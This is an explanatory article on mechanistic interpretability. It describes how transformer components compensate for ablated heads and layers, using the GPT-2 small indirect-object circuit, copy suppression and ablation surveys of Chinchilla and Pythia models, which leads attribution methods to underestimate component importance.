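# Why perturbation-based and gradient-based attribution methods underestimate the importance of components in transformers

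## What attribution methods measure and what they assume

An attribution method gives each component of a neural network an attribution score, which estimates how much that component contributes to a particular output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, use these scores to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. In transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, most scores come either from altering a component (perturbation) and measuring how the output changes, or from using gradients to estimate that change without altering the component.

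Perturbation-based and gradient-based methods can both give an important component a low score, because the rest of the network may offset the disturbance. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that the resulting errors are systematic. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that deleting a component may also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about what it was doing.

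### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, which is a score for that token coming next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

The model keeps one vector per token position between input and output, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a later layer cannot overwrite earlier content and can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that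 some parts of real models do this.

Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of each position it can attend to. A softmax turns these products, called attention scores, into attention weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, then multiplies the average by a final matrix to get its output. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs and adds the result to the stream in a fixed direction. From here on, "component" means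 any part that adds its output to the residual stream, whether an attention head, an attention layer, a neuron or an MLP layer.

Every layer reads the stream through a normalization step, which divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. One last normalization comes before the logits, so that at each position

r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

logits = W · Norm(r)

where r is the final residual stream, each C is one component's output (the original token encoding counts as one too), and W is the unembedding matrix, with one row of weights per vocabulary token. Suppose the divisor inside the normalization stays at the value it took on the prompt. Then the step from r to the logits is linear, and the logit of any token is a sum with one term per component, plus a constant. That decomposition makes it possible to speak of a single head's contribution to a single word.

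### Disturbing a component

Ablation is the older of the two procedures. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with another value, lets the computation continue, and compares the final logits with those of the unmodified run. The researcher has to choose which replacement value to use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a head writes nearly the same large vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head will do damage that has little to do with the current prompt. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which preserves any such constant. Implementations vary. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*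 (2024), for example, computes a separate average for each token position from 20,000 samples, and also proposes a variant that uses whichever constant hurts the model's performance least. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input. The component really does produce this output, although it may fit badly with everything else in the residual stream.

Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the value of one component, such as the output of an MLP layer, with the stored one. If this makes "Paris" more likely and "Rome" less likely, the component carried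 information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Since both prompts are English, factual and about the location of a building, components that deal only with those shared features have nearly the same value in both runs, and swapping them changes little.

The swap can go in either direction. Inserting values from a contrasting prompt into a run that shows the behaviour, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting values from the run that shows the behaviour into the contrasting one, which they call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two can give very different results for the same component, and an example below shows why. Ablations belong with noising because they all start from the intact run and test what breaks.

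Computing a score also requires reducing the output to one number. The usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A component that raises the logits of all city names by the same amount doesn't change this difference. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, while probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

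Testing every component this way takes a lot of computation, because each one needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model from input to output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each position. Researchers studying how information flows must also test the connections between components. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test model in the field, has on the order of 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

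### Estimating the disturbance with gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all internal values in one backward pass from the output to the input. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients instead of patching. If the gradient stays roughly constant between a component's current value and its value on the contrasting prompt, then multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two values approximates the effect of swapping one for the other. This is a first-order Taylor approximation.

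Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to connections, under the name edge attribution patching. In the notation of Edin and colleagues, the score for the connection from an earlier component i to a later component j is

I(i→j) = (aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂z/∂hⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of component i on the original prompt, ãᵢ is its output on the contrasting prompt, hⱼ is the input to component j, and z is the output of interest, for instance a logit difference. Since a and h are vectors, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. If they were single numbers, and component i output 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one, and the slope of z with respect to hⱼ were 0.4, the score would be (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. Replacing the 3 with the 1 along this one connection should therefore lower z by about 0.8. Syed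 and colleagues sort the connections by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top ones as the circuit.

The calculation takes two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass, however many connections there are. Nanda compares this with patching for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient version takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so patching needs about 30,000 times as much.

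Kramár and colleagues use attribution estimates as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect, then run actual activation patching on the highest-ranked ones. Patching reveals which of these scores were too high, but a component whose score is far too low may never be tested. For this reason, Nanda considers missed components a worse fault in such a tool than false alarms.

### Direct and total effects

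Replacing a component early in the model can affect the logits in two ways. The component's own term in the sum changes, and the terms of later components may also change because they now read a different residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two definitions from causal inference to distinguish these effects.

The total effect of altering a component is the change in output when the rest of the network is free to respond. Ordinary ablation and activation patching measure this. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher holds every other component at its value from the unaltered run, so that the alteration reaches the logits only directly through the residual stream. Once the normalization divisor is fixed, the logits are a sum, so researchers can compute the direct effect without a second run of the model by multiplying the component's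 output by the row of the unembedding matrix for the token in question. A component can have a direct effect only on the prediction at its own token position, because information reaches other positions only through later attention heads.

Gradient scores estimate a component's total effect. Backpropagation runs through all the later layers, so a component's gradient includes how those layers would respond to a small change in it. When Nanda writes that attribution patching varies one value while "holding everything else fixed", he means that no second component is perturbed at the same time, though later components can still change in response to the first.

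Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap between the two effects into a measurement. They write

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Their example is a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. They replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which as a rule contributes about nothing to that token, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If nothing else in the model reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The missing 0.3 has to come from somewhere, and since the logit is a sum there are only a few places to look: later heads and MLP layers that now contribute more (or oppose less), and the final normalization, whose divisor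 may have changed.

The measure can be negative. A head with a positive direct effect may also supply information that later components need, so that removing it has a total effect larger than its direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. One would naively expect this to be the normal case, and McGrath and colleagues spell out why: ablating a layer destroys its own contribution and may damage those of later layers, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect.

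### The assumption both procedures share

Treating an attribution score as a measure of importance assumes that disturbing an important component by itself produces a correspondingly large change in the output. McGrath and colleagues remark that this looks like a reasonable definition of importance, and it would be for a machine whose parts do separate jobs. The problem is the assumption that components can be assessed one at a time. Edin and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits treat components as independent and measure each by disturbing it individually.

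Gradient methods also assume that the output changes roughly linearly between the component's two values. Much of the work on improving these methods has focused on this assumption. But even a gradient method that predicted the result of every ablation perfectly would still be wrong about importance wherever the ablation is wrong.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logic circuit to show how this comes about. Three components A, B and C sit inside a larger network. Only C connects to the output, and C is on if A or B is on. Let a and b be the values of A and B, each 1 when on and 0 when off. To allow for slopes as well as switches, write C's value as

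C = a + b − ab

which gives 1 whenever at least one of the inputs is 1, and 0 when both are 0.

On the prompt of interest, A and B are both on, so C = a + b − ab = 1. Ablating A by setting a to 0 leaves C at 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and ablating only B also leaves C unchanged, so both components score zero. Ablating both together reduces C to 0 and removes the behaviour. Attribution patching also scores A at zero, because the slope of C with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when B is on. By symmetry, it scores B at zero too. The linear estimate therefore matches the result of ablating each component alone exactly, and both methods give A and B the same score as a component with no connection to C.

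Denoising gets this example right. It starts from the contrasting prompt, where A and B are both off, and switching either one on raises C from 0 to 1. The slope at that point is also 1. In an AND circuit, where C needs both inputs, noising finds both of them, but denoising either one alone does nothing. A real model may contain both arrangements, and researchers don't know in advance where each one occurs, so denoising alone can miss components.

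Transformers contain OR-like arrangements. Some heads take over when others fail, and within a single head the softmax can shift attention to another position that holds the same information. This compensation is often partial, so an important component gets a reduced score instead of zero. Whether the reduction matters depends on how the score is used. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide whether to include each component, and that a few components are usually far more important than the rest. Those components will still be included even if their scores are considerably reduced. This decision goes wrong for borderline components, particularly if compensation is much stronger for some than for others.

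### Underestimated compared with what?

To say that a score is too low is to compare it with some better figure, and the literature uses two.

One standard for judging whether ablation underestimates a component is the component's direct effect. In the example with the head, ablation gives 0.2 and the direct effect is 0.5, so ablation underestimates the head by 0.3. This comparison takes little compute and is available for every component on every prompt, but it covers only what a component writes straight to the logits. In the OR circuit, A acts entirely through C, so its direct effect is zero, the same as its ablation effect, and the comparison shows no underestimate. The comparison can also show an underestimate where there arguably is none. Rushing and Nanda describe an earlier component that adds x to a logit and a later one that routinely responds by subtracting 0.7x in the intact model.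 Ablating the earlier component lowers the logit by 0.3x, which is 0.7x less than its direct effect but exactly the difference it makes to the model's final output.

The other figure is the joint effect, the change in output when the researcher alters several components at once. In the OR circuit, the joint effect of A and B is 1, while their separate effects add up to 0. The joint effect includes influence that passes through other components, so it detects cases that the direct effect misses. However, the researcher must choose which components to alter together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test them all. The joint effect of a group also does not determine how to divide the credit among its members.

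The errors we can detect in an attribution score depend on the standard we compare it with. Suppose one head does a job and a second head stays idle unless the first fails. Ablating the first head does little damage because the second takes over, and the first head's direct effect shows that this ablation score is too low. The second head has no direct or total effect in the intact model, so its score of zero is correct by either standard, but removing it matters once the first head is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, in the extreme case, no score computed for one component at a time on the intact model, whether from its activation, gradient or ablation, can distinguish a perfectly idle substitute from a component that does nothing.

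## A documented case: backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first recorded case of compensation in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. The researchers had found three attention heads that supply the answer, and they removed all three at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The model still gave the right answer, by almost the same margin.

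### The task and its circuit

The task is indirect object identification. One prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once, so a model can answer correctly by discarding the repeated name and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and either name could come first.

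The model's score is its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

Mean ablation removed a head by replacing its output with its average over a modified set of prompts, which follow the same templates but mention three different names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not the information that one name occurs twice. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved that information too, because all of those prompts repeat a name.

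They found the heads by path patching rather than ablation. In path patching, the researcher takes one head's output on a three-name prompt and sends it along chosen paths only, while every other attention head keeps its original output. When the chosen path leads straight to the final residual stream, the result is close to the head's direct effect, except that MLP layers can still respond. Only a few of the model's 144 heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference by this route. The team then worked backwards to the heads that influence these, and ended with a circuit of 26 heads. Four groups of heads in the circuit matter here. In each head's label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from 0.

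| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and lower its logit |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter mainly once the name movers are gone |

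The name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by passing names directly through each head's weights. For all three heads, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers have the same attention pattern but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this is a form of hedging, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

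The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. Replacing their outputs with outputs from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher by nearly as much as the logit for "Mary" had been. The remaining three groups, in earlier layers, detect that a name has occurred before.

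### What happened when the name movers were gone

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56. Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the heads removed and compared the results with those from the intact model.

The negative name movers now reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even increased it. Several other heads that had previously added slightly to the logit difference were now its main contributors. The team selected the eight of these that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. A backup here is a component that contributes little in the intact model but much more when another component is missing.

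The eight backup heads behave differently from one another, and Wang and colleagues describe their choice of these eight as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The model's layout raises a further doubt about 9.0 and 9.7. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can be affected by removing 9.6 or 9.9, and 10.0 comes after them. Their outputs must therefore be identical before and after the removal, and any growth in their measured effect has to come from later MLP layers or the final normalization. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which measures interaction terms between heads in this circuit, finds the pattern expected of a backup in five of the eight.

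The central observation has held up better than the list. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, about 11%. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study with their own software and found the same three name movers and two negative name movers at the top of the direct-effect ranking. When they mean-ablated the three name movers, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. They rightly say this is no evidence that the heads are necessary. A researcher who had only the ablation result could wrongly conclude that the heads play no part in the task.

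Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake because they looked for name movers with path patching first and ablated them only afterwards. Path patching to the logits holds the other attention heads fixed, so no backup head could respond during the search. If they had started by ablating heads and looking for large drops in logit difference, the results would have led them towards the S-inhibition heads, because the model doesn't compensate for losing those. The circuit's logit difference is 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, but still 2.11 without the three name movers.

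Wang and colleagues hypothesized that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen internal values to zero at each step. A network trained this way may become robust to the failure of its parts. McGrath and colleagues later examined a model trained without dropout.

### How redundancy complicates testing a circuit

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the average after ablating everything outside the circuit C. The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, or how close F(C) is to F(M). For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance.

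Backups make this test too weak. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backups and the negative name movers. Its gap is only 0.1, which makes it the more faithful of the two by this measure. Nothing in the test requires a circuit to include heads that are nearly idle while the name movers work. So the team added a second criterion, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit's heads,

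F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

Removing K should affect the circuit in the same way as the model. If K is the set of name movers, the simpler circuit has nothing left that copies names to the output, while the whole model still performs at 95%. The two sides of the formula therefore differ greatly, which shows that the circuit is missing the backup heads.

Testing every subset is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole groups such as all the name movers. Their full circuit did well on these tests, and the simpler one did badly. They also ran a greedy search, which builds up a subset one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. It found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mostly combined heads from several groups, such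 as two name movers with three heads from much earlier layers, and the team could not say what the subsets had in common. The full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one on the greedy search. The model therefore contained compensation that the circuit did not account for, even though the team had deliberately looked for redundancy.

Redundancy also affects the opposite check, minimality, which asks whether each head in the circuit is needed. Removing a backup from an intact circuit would say little about it. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed themselves to remove some other set of heads first and then asked whether the head in question made a difference. Their results trace the circuit's decline step by step. Removing 9.9 takes the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and removing 10.0 as well takes it to 1.91. Removing the last name mover, 9.6, raises it to 2.11. The team then removed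 six of the backups one after another, and the figure fell to 0.81. (The starting value of 2.62 is lower than the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies, so the steps are safer to rely on than the levels.)

The three name movers account for a drop of 0.51 in this sequence, and the six backups for a drop of 1.30, although the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model. The credit each head gets depends largely on the order of removal. Head 9.6 has one of the largest direct effects in the model, yet removing it at that point improves the answer, which suggests that later heads more than made up for its loss. The minimality score depends on the size of a change, not its sign, so 9.6 still passes the test. The last two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, pass only narrowly. After all the name movers and negative heads have been removed, removing either backup lowers the logit difference from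 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original value.

### Copy suppression

A behavior called copy suppression partly explains the change in the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text, outside the task in which Wang and colleagues had found it, and identified this behavior as the head's main function. For example, if the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier components may already predict "love", copied from the context. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

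The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when 10.7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. The team also fed the head an artificial query that contained only the prediction of one token. The head attended most to the predicted token for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

An ablation experiment measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing everything else the head does. For each earlier token in the text, it kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit, and only for the 5% of tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. It then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By this metric, the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect that a mean ablation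 of its direct contribution would have destroyed, but the figure is 45% by absolute change in prediction error. Some other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% under versions of the procedure, though none scores as high as head 10.7 on KL divergence.

In the name task, head 10.7 suppresses the correct prediction. The name movers strengthen the prediction of "Mary", a word from the context, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and weaken that prediction, though not enough to change the model's top choice. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker and the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this link by replacing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. The extra attention to "Mary" over "John" shrank to 0.08 in head 10.7 and to 0.0006 in 11.10. This is erasure, where a later component writes against what an earlier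 one wrote, so removing the earlier one also removes the opposition.

They also estimated how much of the compensation comes from this source. For every head downstream of the name movers, they measured its contribution to the logit difference before and after ablation, and divided the change by the total change across all downstream components. The two negative heads together account for 39%. (The text of the paper describes an ablation of all three name movers, while the caption of the relevant plot mentions only those in layer 9.)

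The backups, by contrast, attend less to a name when a name mover writes that name to the residual stream, and more when the name mover is ablated. Because they copy what they attend to, they then add to the logit of "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found this relationship by multiplying the heads' weight matrices together, over 141 names. Both the backups and the negative heads respond to what the name movers write, and they already do so in the intact model, so neither needs a way to detect damage. Ahmad and colleagues add that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach in this circuit respond in proportion to the disturbance, whereas a mechanism that switched on only in response to damage would have a threshold.

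It is still unclear what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested the obvious candidate, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". When they removed it from the name movers' output, most backups behaved much as before. Some other part of the output must be suppressing them, but the team did not identify it. Even 10.7's attention depended slightly more on the rest of the name movers' output than on the "Mary" direction.

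In Rushing and Nanda's example, a later component routinely subtracts part of what an earlier one adds. The negative heads resemble that later component, so their share of the compensation does not make the name movers' ablation score unfairly low. The backup heads' share does, because they take over work that the name movers were doing.

Negative heads can also mask each other's effects. When 10.7 is ablated, it no longer suppresses the copied prediction, so 11.10 suppresses it more. In the minimality results of Wang and colleagues, the circuit's logit difference is 2.62 with both heads, 3.13 without 11.10, 3.27 without 10.7, and 4.07 without either. Removing both heads therefore raises the logit difference by 1.45, more than the 1.16 obtained by adding the separate gains. An attribution method that looks only for components that help the right answer may miss these heads altogether.

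### How far one circuit generalizes

The case shows that a trained language model can lose the heads that write its answer and barely change its output. Separate research groups have repeated the removal, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduces the backup effect by ablating whole groups of heads. The circuit is now used to test new methods because few others have a published list of backups. Gong and colleagues score their conditional-removal method by how well it recovers the eight backup heads on that list. But the list came from a 2% threshold and includes two heads whose output cannot respond to the name movers, so a method that produces a different list is not necessarily wrong.

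One narrow task provides little evidence of how common compensation is. Rushing and Nanda criticize the early work on self-repair for not looking at individual heads across general text. A narrow task may even exaggerate redundancy, because two heads that do different things across all text may look interchangeable on sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. When they ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token, so the backups seem to have regular functions outside the original task.

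GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. Evidence that the findings carry over to GPT-2 medium, the next size up, is mixed but mostly encouraging. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads with a direct effect did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complicated behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed their procedure closely on GPT-2 medium and recovered the same main route as in GPT-2 small, from heads that detect the repeated name through inhibition heads to mover heads. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, and a weaker form in some models from another family. But in a separately trained copy of GPT-2 small, they found a head that opposed the right name less after an ablation but attended to both names equally,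 unlike the copy-suppression heads in the original.

Differences of this kind between near-identical models may be normal. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. In two training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed, the smallest set they found had one head in one run and five in the other, with task accuracies of 99% and 97%. They applied the same analysis to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, and concluded that a model's behaviour does not determine its circuit. Which heads back up the name movers, and how many do, may also vary between training runs.

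## Surveys of pretrained models: removing layers and heads one at a time

The circuit for completing names handles one narrow task in one small model. To find out how common compensation is, researchers then removed layers and heads one at a time from larger models, first on prompts about facts and then on ordinary text. They found compensation across model sizes and families, though it was rarely complete. A good part of it came from later components that had counteracted the removed one and stopped once it was gone.

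### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It has 32 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that break off just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the next word should be "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary.

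They then resample-ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, at the last token. A single replacement gave noisy results, so they used 15 replacement prompts and averaged the 15 effects. (Mean ablation averages at an earlier stage: it averages the outputs and then measures one effect.)

Contrary to the naive expectation, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the last layers. The poor correlation alone is weak evidence of compensation. Early layers send their output to other layers and not straight to the logits, so they have large total effects and almost no direct effects even without compensation. The smaller total effect is stronger evidence, since damage to later layers that help the prediction would make the total effect larger.

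To find where the missing effect had gone, the team computed the direct effect of every layer before and after each ablation, and summed the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

The sum includes all layers after the ablated one. For an ablated attention layer, it starts with the MLP layer in the same block. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit. When we remove it, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.3 to 1.1, and a later MLP layer's rises from −1.0 to −0.4. The compensation is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2, if we ignore the final normalization.

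Both kinds of change occurred in the model. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew lost heads. Several later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This is erasure, as with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

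For each layer, the team then fitted a straight line that predicts the compensation on a prompt from the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope is the share of the lost contribution that later layers make up. The line fit best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 for every layer past 13, so removing one of these layers still lowered the logit. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

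The 92% measures how regular the compensation is, and most of that compensation is not the Hydra effect in the narrow sense, in which other attention layers take over. In early layers, changes in later attention layers make up more of the compensation. By layer 22, the MLP response predicts it better, and at layer 23, where compensation is most predictable, almost all of it comes from MLP layers erasing less.

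DeepMind trained this model without dropout or any similar technique, so dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues had suggested, cannot explain compensation in general. Dropout may still add to compensation in models that use it. It is unclear why models learn to compensate, because layers never fail in normal use and parameters spent on tolerating such failures look wasted. McGrath and colleagues guess that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

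### Takeover and erasure look the same to an ablation

A pair of toy models in the same paper shows why an ablation score cannot separate the two kinds of response. An input u sets an early component x, so that normally x = u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is a later component that can depend on both. Ablation sets x to 0.

In the erasure model, f = −x. The output is u − u = 0 in the intact model and 0 − 0 = 0 after the ablation. In the self-repair model, f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u + 0 = u in the intact model and 0 + u = u after the ablation.

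Ablating x doesn't change the output of either model, although x has a direct effect of u in both. Comparing the direct effect with the effect of ablation therefore indicates complete compensation in both models. A score of zero is reasonable for the erasure model, where nothing x contributes survives to the output, but misleading for the self-repair model, where x supplies the whole output. The self-repair model also needs a switch that responds to any departure from x = u, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation in real models is the release of an opposition that was already active.

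Partial erasure looks like partial repair in the measurements. In the example from Rushing and Nanda, a later component cancels 0.7 of every 1 that an earlier one adds. Removing the earlier one therefore produces a net change of −0.3, and their formula gives a self-repair of −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. This is 70% of the direct effect, the same share as in the middle layers of Chinchilla, even though no other component has taken over the removed one's function.

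Rushing and Nanda use the term "erasure" only when the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drives both, the later component still subtracts after the earlier one is removed, and the logit falls by the full 1. A researcher therefore can't identify erasure from a negative direct effect alone and has to intervene on the earlier component.

### Single heads on ordinary text

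Removing a whole layer is drastic, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda instead removed individual attention heads and used general text. They resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and measured self-repair on the correct next token. The text was 1 million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They repeated this on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using less text for some of them.

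Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens on which the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. On those tokens, the model compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers. These included heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them because Pythia models compute the two in parallel. Only the final normalization could compensate for these heads, and Rushing and Nanda estimate that it can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect.

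On average, removing one of these heads still lowered the correct token's logit slightly, but the effect varied widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, compensation was visible on average but differed greatly from token to token. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the direct effect, even though 20.14 has substantial direct effects. On some tokens, compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

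They had suspected that the scatter in the Chinchilla study came from removing too much at once, but it persisted when they removed single heads. They reject any simple rule such as "later components restore 70% of what late heads contribute". If the rate of compensation were constant, researchers could correct for it by dividing every ablation score by the same number, and the ranking of heads would be right even without the correction. Because the rate varies, even the ranking on a particular prompt is uncertain.

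Average percentages of compensation can also mislead, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects can dominate them. For example, if a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and later components change by 0.2, compensation is 2,000% of the direct effect. When Rushing and Nanda give percentages, they use only the tokens with the highest direct effects and limit each value to between 0 and 100%. They warn that both choices strongly affect the result.

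### Neurons that stop opposing

The Chinchilla study described erasure at the level of whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M they removed head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each of these tokens they chose the neuron that compensated most. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that lowered it. Choosing neurons this way favours the pattern to some extent, because a neuron whose direct effect rises unusually far is more likely to have started low.

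Rushing and Nanda then removed one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons of the last MLP layer by how much they compensated. The compensation was highly concentrated for head 30.8 in Llama-7B, where the top neuron out of 11,008 in the layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. They call the mechanism sparse anti-erasure, because removing the head also removes the erasure that a few neurons had performed on its output.

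The neurons that compensate vary with the text. On the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most for head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators more than 16% of the time. Different neurons may suppress different groups of related words. A researcher therefore could not prevent the compensation for this head by holding the same few neurons constant on every prompt.
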